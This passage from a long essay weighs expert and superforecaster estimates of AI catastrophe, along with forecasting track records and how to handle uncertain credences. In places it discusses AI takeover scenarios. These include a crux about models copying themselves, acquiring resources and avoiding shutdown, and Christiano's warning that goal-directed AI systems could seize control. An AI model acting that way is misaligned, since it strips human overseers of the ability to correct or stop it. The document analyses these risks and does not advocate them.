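| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version with 65 predictions, including those made since 2000 by 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others. Among these, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI by 2033, the median AI researcher by 2051 and the median "other" by 2101.

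A difference between experts' and laypeople's forecasts doesn't show that the experts are more accurate. People who think AGI is close are more likely to try to build it, so we would expect AGI researchers to give early dates even if they had no special knowledge. AI Impacts also found that people who announce a date in public tend to give one about ten years earlier than similar people who answer surveys, perhaps because people with startling predictions are keener to publish them. Grace's correction therefore only removes a piece of evidence for parity. Evidence against parity would have to come from forecasts whose dates have passed.

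### A tournament on threats to humanity

The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute ran it partly to learn whether accurate short-range forecasters take a different view of long-range risks. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists worked on 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote up their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

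The organisers defined extinction as a population below 5,000. They also asked about a catastrophe, meaning that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
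| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, compared with 88 superforecasters, so a slightly different choice of experts could have produced a noticeably different median. Another figure from the tournament, 6%, covers extinction by 2100 from any cause and includes experts on every subject, as one of the organisers explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People often misquote it as the experts' estimate of extinction from AI. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from any cause was 1%.

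The organisers couldn't pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions that went beyond 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which people also predict what the other forecasters will say and score better the closer they get. The hope is that people who are good at this are also good at forecasting, and some evidence supports this over short ranges.

The best fifth of each group at reciprocal scoring gave much lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100: 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. These figures are weak evidence that the experts are alarmist, because the top fifth of the experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters beat experts at this only when predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. More fundamentally, reciprocal scoring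 gives people feedback on one another's opinions, so if a mistake is widespread, the people who make it will tend to score best.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after four months of argument, neither the specialists nor the generalists had materially changed the other side's views, although both had an incentive to share their best arguments. Lewis thinks a dissenter who fails to persuade an expert should take that as a sign that the argument is weaker than it seems. By that standard, both groups had reason to doubt their own arguments.

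In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070 and then to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster's answer was 1%, up from an ordinary estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI among those who took the survey. The experts went from 2% to 6%. Their estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about what happens once AGI exists, and only a small part from the experts expecting AI to advance sooner.

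### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups on four measures of AI progress. Three are scores on tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). The fourth is when an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

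| | Probability AI experts gave to what happened | Probability superforecasters gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Together, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the four questions were independent, and by roughly 3 to 1 if they counted as one piece of evidence. The right figure is somewhere in between and probably closer to 3 to 1, because the questions were far from independent, with all four answers depending largely on how fast language models improved.

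The questions on climate technology weaken this as evidence that AI researchers know something generalists don't, because climate experts were further off than superforecasters. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the climate experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

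In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or they may just have had a specialist's usual enthusiasm in a period when optimistic forecasts happened to be right. Four questions about AI aren't enough to tell which. The evidence of skill is stronger for the proliferation specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study, because they both identified the countries that would build a bomb and gave fewer false alarms.

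Across all the questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap between these groups and the public was much larger. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. Forecasters' hunches were therefore considerably better than laypeople's on these questions, though this leaves open how good they are on questions nobody can check. Part of the gap may reflect effort, since the participants had months to work on their answers, but a dissenter who has put in little effort would have the same disadvantage as the public.

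Even so, the typical participant did worse than two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to assume that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It did slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend. At least for questions like these, this is a reason for experts and dissenters alike not to rely only on their own forecasts.

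### Why accuracy told us so little about risk

The institute also compared the accuracy of people's forecasts up to 2025 with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

So neither side can currently cite this tournament to show that the good forecasters agree with them. For three reasons, however, the result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for judging long-range risk.

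The correlation is between accuracy and how worried people were, because nobody knows yet who was right about 2100. Suppose the true risk is 3%, that good forecasters all say about 3%, and that half the bad ones say 0.01% while the other half say 30%. Skill would then carry over perfectly to the question about 2100, yet the correlation between accuracy and worry could be close to zero because the bad forecasters miss in both directions. To detect this, one could check whether the accurate forecasters agreed with each other more closely than the inaccurate ones did.

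Another difficulty is that 38 questions measure skill poorly, especially when many of them have an obvious answer that nearly everyone gives. Noise in a measurement weakens any correlation with it. If *R* is the reliability of the accuracy scores, meaning the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting skill rather than luck, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √R.

If *R* were 0.3 (a guess for illustration), a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and worry would show up as only 0.22. Chance also has a larger effect in smaller groups. With 169 participants, it will often produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction, and with 30 AI experts, one of up to 0.36. A fairly strong relationship among the AI experts could therefore have gone unnoticed.

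Finally, the accuracy scores covered all 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Someone could have earned a good score by knowing about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Skill at forecasting AI in particular might correlate with a certain view of AI risk, but that would be hard to detect with so few AI questions.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will help, but this is another question about capability, and the survey after the tournament suggests that people who agreed about capability would still disagree about extinction.

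### The search for a question that would settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a better short-range question through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design the tests together. It brought in 22 people who disagreed sharply. The "concerned" group, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

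The aim was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds and would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and afterwards each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet neither group moved far toward the other, and they expected one of their best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

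This figure is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely people thought them. An answer that surprised one side could narrow the gap more. The figure also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points, so changes in very small probabilities barely affect it. Suppose bad news raised a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 1% and left a worried participant's at 20%. The gap would shrink by about 4% in percentage points but by 40% in log-odds, because the sceptic would now think a catastrophe eight times as likely as before.

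A sceptic who moved that far would have learned a lot. But people at 1% and 20% would still disagree about what governments should do, and they would have used up one of the best tests that 22 well-informed people could devise. The result counts against the hope, which the table of adjacent questions might encourage, that a few years of evidence will bring the two sides together. It doesn't show which side is too stubborn, because whichever side is right about the risk should not move much after one test.

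### Yudkowsky's record

If experts have to show their record, so do the people who reject their view. Lewis's question, "How are you better?", is worth putting to Eliezer Yudkowsky, because he is far more pessimistic than most AI researchers and many people have formed their opinion of the danger by reading him.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined Yudkowsky's forecasting record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He concluded that readers should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is clever and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He didn't try to refute Yudkowsky's arguments.

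Two of his examples are old but fairly clear, and neither forecast came true. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and probably to wipe out humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI that would overtake humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel's other examples are easier to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a small AI project might suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else without enormous computing power. Hanson expected many projects to advance more gradually, learning from one another. Since then, progress has taken vast amounts of computing power and several companies have stayed close together, which seems to favor Hanson. Yudkowsky has replied that in another respect events went even further his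 way than he had predicted, because simple, general learning methods quickly outdid systems that people had filled with specialist knowledge. As with the Bank of Japan, each side can cite part of the record in its favor.

Replies to the post focused on how Garfinkel chose his examples. Yudkowsky objected to the use of opinions from his youth. He had long ago disowned everything he wrote up to 2001, telling readers to treat it as the work of a different person with the same name. Others complained that Garfinkel had collected failures and left out successes, the biggest being that Yudkowsky took the danger of AI seriously about two decades before most researchers did.

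Both objections have some merit. A forecast somebody made at 20 is weaker evidence about them at 42, but it still counts for something if they predicted then, as they do now, that a new technology would arrive suddenly and kill everyone. A selective list of failures can show that someone is fallible but not how often they are right, and a selective list of successes has the same weakness. Taking AI seriously early was impressive, but it is much better evidence that AI is dangerous than that extinction is nearly certain.

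Yudkowsky has seldom put probabilities and dates on checkable events, so no one can score him as the tournament's forecasters were scored. The Olympiad is a rare exception. In late 2021 he put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 16% or more, while Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, put it at 8%. The result favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano by at least 2 to 1. It also favoured him over the tournament's superforecasters, who gave 2.3%, by about 7 to 1, and over its AI experts by nearly 2 to 1, although the questions were not worded identically.

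Yudkowsky deserves credit for that. If somebody had thought him and the superforecasters equally good judges of AI progress, this result would raise their confidence in him from 50% to about 88%, because he had rated it seven times as likely as the superforecasters had. But this was only one question, and he too thought the outcome was unlikely. The question was also about how capable AI would become, whereas his view of what capable AI will do is what sets him apart from most experts.

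Daniel Kokotajlo is a worried dissenter with a better record. In 2021 he published a detailed story about AI up to 2026, which he later graded in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Williams (2026), who is sceptical that superintelligence will soon transform the world, agrees in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the story has held up surprisingly well.

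Many people have written stories about the future, and we hear about the ones that came true. One way around this selection problem is to look at the forecaster's next forecast. Kokotajlo was later lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which superhuman AI takes control from humanity. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Kokotajlo's own organisation estimates that, overall, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Two good forecasts in a row are hard to put down to luck, so his views on the pace of AI deserve extra weight, but no one has yet been able to check the part of the scenario that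 involves catastrophe.

Dissenters who think the danger is negligible should face the same questions. Some of them have relied on AI progress stalling, a prediction that has fared poorly. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was among the few who foresaw how fast AI would advance in mathematics. Todd recalls that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Anyone who put the risk at one in a million because they were sure AI would never get this far should now give up that estimate. Those who based it on expecting very capable AI to remain an obedient tool haven't had their belief tested in the same way, although the incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt it.

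### What forecasters expect now

The tournament's estimates are four years old. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert thinks there is an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects it to do so by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. AGI here means a commercial system that can outperform all but the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. This demanding definition partly explains why the dates are so far off.

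In 2022 the superforecasters expected much less of AI than the experts did. They have now caught up, and on some questions they expect more. Asked when a model would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the panel's median expert said 2030 and its median superforecaster said 2028. The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and farming a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

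Feedback seems to have worked here. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, learned that they had, and changed their minds by more than the people who had been less wrong. It is therefore no longer accurate to cite them as a group who think progress will be slow.

They may still not have changed enough. In the same survey, both groups forecast how long a task models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The starting point was an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

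Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts like these and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one in September 2026, and in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. But the cautious forecasters were right about the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

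Forecasters who do well on other subjects also underestimate AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that this is true of specialised AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about politics and economics. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander notes that some experts don't think this is a real anomaly. A run of surprises in the same direction could come from a single mistake, as with the four AI questions in the tournament. But the forecasters who made that mistake had excellent records elsewhere, which is a good reason to check anyone's record on AI before deferring to them about it.

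The newest figures on catastrophe come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The survey used the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, but the panel answered separately for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

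| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, but they are, if anything, slightly more worried about serious accidents. Some of the panel's disagreement about a full catastrophe was over whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time to prevent one.

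In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The panel's median is lower, even on the assumption of rapid progress, although AI has since advanced faster than almost anyone expected. The two groups differ, so the lower median doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The tournament's figure came from 30 people, many of whom had chosen to spend months discussing threats to human survival, while the panel is broader and includes economists and people in industry. The choice of experts seems to affect the estimate at least as much as four years of news about AI.

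## Deciding how much less certain everyone should be

According to the parity argument, missing feedback puts experts and dissenters on an equal footing. The missing feedback could instead be a reason for both groups to be less confident. Few people would object to that, but it is hard to say what it would require in practice.

Someone estimating a quantity, such as the size of a fish population, can express less certainty by widening their range. This is less straightforward for an AI catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't, because a probability is already a statement of uncertainty. Someone at 3% who becomes less sure might move to a less extreme number such as 10%, replace 3% with a range such as 0.5% to 15%, or stay at 3% but expect new evidence to change their estimate easily.

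### How firmly to hold a number

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses three coins in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* to show how a probability differs from the knowledge behind it. The first coin is fair. You suspect the second is biased, but you don't know which way. The third may actually be something else, such as a roulette wheel or an election, and someone has labelled half the outcomes "heads" without telling you which half. Your probability of heads should be 50% in each case, though you know a lot about the first coin and almost nothing about the third. The 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, not how much you know about them.

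Ten heads in a row should barely change what you expect from a coin you know to be fair, but should make you fairly sure that the suspect coin favours heads. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, calls a credence resilient if new evidence would barely change it. He recommends giving a precise credence and saying how far it would probably move. His example is a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan this year, which he would expect to change by 6 percentage points if he spent another five hours on it. The change could be in either direction, because anyone who expected to end up higher should have raised their credence already.

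Lewis prefers this to vague wording or round numbers. Rounding 12% to 10% introduces an error of a sixth, which carries into every calculation that uses the figure. When nobody will ever learn the true answer, he suggests guessing how far a better judge's estimate would be from yours. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 3% could add that they wouldn't be surprised if a more careful version of themselves said 0.5% or 15%.

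This seems the most natural response to missing feedback, since it doesn't make people change an estimate merely because nobody has checked it. But it does make them more willing to change it when they meet a good argument or a well-informed person who disagrees.

A credence can also remain stable because no relevant evidence appears. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, both sides expected one of the best available tests to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Stability due to a lack of evidence doesn't show that either side's view is well supported.

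### What a range can guide

In the forum post *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student working on how to quantify AI risk puts the chance of AI at or above human level within 10 to 40 years at between 5% and 95%. The student puts the chance that such AI would then cause a permanent catastrophe at between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the two low ends gives one in 20,000, and multiplying the two high ends gives about 90%.

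The student's reasons are easy to sympathise with. Their opinion keeps changing with whatever they have just read, and people who know more disagree with one another. AI safety researchers may be the right experts, but they chose the field because they were worried. Many other researchers dismiss arguments they don't seem to have considered.

Even a range as wide as 0.1% to 95% settles some decisions. Anyone who holds it should reject a plan that is safe only if the risk from human-level AI is one in a million, and should support any precaution that would be worth taking at a risk of 0.1%. But the range doesn't settle a choice that depends on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 50%. Taking the midpoint doesn't solve this, because the midpoint is about 48% in percentage points and about 12% in log-odds.

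Philosophers have a formal version of this idea, in which a person's beliefs are represented by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. When evidence arrives, every member updates. Suppose we see something ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The member at 0.1% goes to 1%, and the member at 95% goes to 99.5%. Both move up by the same amount in log-odds, so the range between them stays the same width on that scale.

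To narrow it, a person needs a reason to dismiss some of the committee. The student asks readers for roughly that, either an example of an expert who has clearly weighed the other side's case or a reason to trust one group over another. The student has also noticed that many sceptics, when read closely, concede much of what the worried side claims, and this has influenced the student's view.

Supporters of probability ranges often cite an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think blue is less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for blue fits both choices, but a range does if people also dislike betting on unknown odds.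 This preference seems reasonable to many people who have it.

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, objects that nobody has a good rule for acting on a range of credences. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, then a second bet that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. A person with a single credence will always take at least one, because the first is attractive below 60% and the second above 40%. But each bet looks bad at some credences in your range, so you might turn down both and miss the guaranteed $5.

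You could avoid this by always betting as if your credence were the midpoint, 45%. But then the range doesn't affect anything you do, and Elga asks why evidence too vague to fix a credence should fix your betting odds exactly. Chandler replies that Elga's standard is too strict, and that at least one theory of ranges meets a slightly weaker one.

Similarly, a government that puts the risk from AI anywhere from 0.1% to 95% could refuse to pay for precautions because the risk might be tiny, refuse to support the technology because the risk might be huge, and end up with neither. Elga's argument doesn't prove that the evidence on AI supports only one number. But anyone who has to choose will behave roughly as if they had one, so they may as well work out what it is.

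### Why moving toward the middle needs a starting point

When people tell a doomsayer or a scoffer to be less sure, they usually want a less extreme credence. That is incomplete advice until they say where the person should move to. Suppose everyone moves halfway, in log-odds, from their present credence to some starting point, meaning the credence they would hold if they set aside their own analysis. Halving the distance in log-odds is the same as taking

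new odds = √(old odds × starting odds).

Someone at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. If the starting point is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the new odds are about 1 to 30, a credence of about 3%.

| Present credence | Starting point 1% | Starting point 10% | Starting point 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 59% | 81% |
| 40% | 8% | 21% | 45% |
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| One in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

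A person at 10% who becomes "less certain" could therefore fall to 3% or rise to 25%, depending on the starting point, and a person at 1% might not move at all. Moving exactly halfway is also arbitrary, because how far someone should move depends on how good their reasoning is, which is hard to know without feedback. But people who all move halfway toward the same starting point end up closer together, whatever that point is. The people at 95% and 1% end up half as far apart in log-odds.

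### Three places to start

Past technologies suggest a low starting estimate of the risk. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander considers the argument that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one imaginary invention that killed everyone and one that didn't. The estimated chance that the next invention kills everyone is then 1 in 102, or about 1%.

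Alexander replies that AI might instead belong with the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, after which the earlier one always disappeared. The same rule then gives 13 in 14, or 93%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, since some of the earlier species probably evolved into the later ones, and none of them designed its successor. But the comparison with inventions is also weak because, as Alexander says elsewhere, AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is. We therefore can't estimate the risk by counting past inventions and treating AI as a typical one.

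If you know nothing about a question, the probability you give depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Alexander thinks you should say 50% if somebody asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic" and the words mean nothing to you. Splitting the future into "extinction" and "no extinction" also gives 50% each, but adding "survival under the control of AI" gives a third each.

Alexander makes fun of this kind of counting with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium, and by listing enough such motives one could get the chance that they kill us below 1%. In Elga's example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing about the bag divides what might come next into equally likely cases, and the future of AI is at least as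 hard to divide that way. Alexander himself doesn't start from 50% for AI, and he says people who object to that figure do so because they already know a good deal, such as that the world has lasted a long time.

Another possible starting point is the average view of informed people, who know that past technologies didn't end the world and know some of the reasons why AI might be different. But the average depends on whom you ask. The tournament's medians for extinction were 3% and 0.38%, depending on the group. Using the average also turns the advice to be less certain into deference, because moving halfway to the experts' median is the same as averaging your credence with theirs at equal weights. A dissenter who used the parity argument to avoid deferring would still be deferring if they agreed to become less certain in this way.

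For most people, the informed average still seems the best of the three, because the other two leave out so much of what is known. People can then repeat the calculation from 1% and see whether the difference affects their plans.

### Not knowing is no reason to expect safety

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Alexander quotes, points out that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw their effects, and he thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He concludes that extinction is one distant possibility among many and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy.

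He suspects that people who take this step believe a danger can be disregarded until someone proves it. In early 2020, he recalls, doctors found no study of whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and reassured the public that there was no evidence it could, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Cowen makes a better argument in the same passage. Imagining things being destroyed is easier than seeing how they will hold together, so people who reason about the future from scratch will tend to become more pessimistic the longer they continue. This is an argument from bias, so it would justify discounting some of the worry even if we knew quite a lot.

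The forecaster Nuño Sempere describes another source of bias in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. A small, clever community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous. People who hear those arguments and think they are nonsense usually move on to something else, so nobody puts the same effort into the opposing case. A fair-minded newcomer will then find that the worried side has an answer to everything, much as Christian apologists do. Sempere thinks this should weigh heavily against risk estimates of around 80%, though he still put the risk at about 10% when he wrote the essay in 2023.

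Ignorance isn't a reason to expect a disaster either. Someone who raises their estimate of catastrophe from 1% to 9% only because the future is unknown has treated "unknown" as if it meant "even odds".

### Whether such numbers belong in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these probabilities altogether, both because the history and theory to support them are missing and because exaggerated estimates of tiny risks are so hard to detect. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine a perfect forecaster who knows the true chance of every event, and a second who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, so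 nobody would ever catch a forecaster who inflates every tiny risk to 1%.

They see this as a reason to suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, especially because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. But it is an equal problem for a dissenter who puts the risk at one in a million, because they have no track record to support that figure either.

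Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom without explaining why, and that "a forecaster said 10%" isn't an explanation. Their example is a limit on releasing AI models openly, which would definitely burden some people because of a speculative danger. They don't object to private decision-makers using forecasts. So this argument could be right even if 3% is a sensible credence for a person to hold, and it gives nobody a reason to lower theirs.

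In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help under a range of risk estimates and do no harm on balance if the risk was negligible. They opposed restricting AI development, which they said would probably increase the risk. A reader commented beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also thought that policies should be beneficial on balance if the risk is high. Both points seem right. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a note that people who want to limit freedom bear the burden of proof, but that is a political principle and can't be used to estimate the risk.

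In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they described AI as a "normal technology", a category in which they also put electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects.

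They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test for it regularly to get early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. They want society's resilience to become central to managing AI risks, with alignment as only one part of the defence.

They give no probability of catastrophe, so the change doesn't show whether they now consider it more likely. But the change makes their approach depend less on ignorance. They are now looking for feedback on a related question whose answer could change their minds, and resilience is the kind of policy they recommended in 2024.

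### A warning with a three-year deadline

Paul Christiano has gone much further. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training AI from human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance of a takeover in that time at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

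A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. The figures are consistent, since a steady risk of about 21% a year gives about a 50% chance over three years. They are far above those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with rapid progress. The questions differ, however, because the panel's question counted only catastrophes that killed more than a tenth of humanity, and a takeover might not.

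Nothing like a takeover has ever happened, so a credence of 50% in one within three years requires very strong evidence, even though 50% may not sound confident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings about Anthropic. This is evidence about capability, and it supports his estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down. That estimate is fairly easy to check, because we will know by the end of 2027 whether superintelligence arrived.

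The rest of the forecast is harder to check. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has at most a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year, then a 10% risk of takeover implies at least a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. Christiano bases that figure partly on the state of research into controlling AI, where he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working on a superintelligence. Mathematical results can't establish the figure. Informed people have disagreed about this step since 2022, and he admits that many don't share his conclusions about what to do.

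His record helps a little. He thought AI was unlikely to win an Olympiad gold by 2025, so he doesn't always expect AI to advance faster than it does. But that is only one question about capability, and the outcome he thought unlikely happened.

Three years of full-speed AI development without a takeover would count against Christiano by about 2 to 1 compared with someone who gave 1%. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) warns against reading too much into warnings that haven't come true. Anyone who warns early enough, without knowing exactly when the danger will come, may have to repeat the warning several times before it proves right, and people will have stopped listening by then. This is true, but someone who warns of a danger that doesn't exist will have the same record. The sensible response is to shift the odds between the two forecasts by 2 to 1 and no further.

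A reader who started at 10%, accepted that Christiano's evidence pointed to 50%, and moved only halfway there in log-odds because nobody can yet check the crucial step would end up at 25%. A reader who started at 1% would end up at 9%.

### When an argument can justify confidence

Scientists are fairly confident about the risk from large asteroids, although no one has seen one wreck a civilisation. They can extrapolate from small impacts, and they can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. They don't need feedback on the whole argument because they have had feedback on each part of it.

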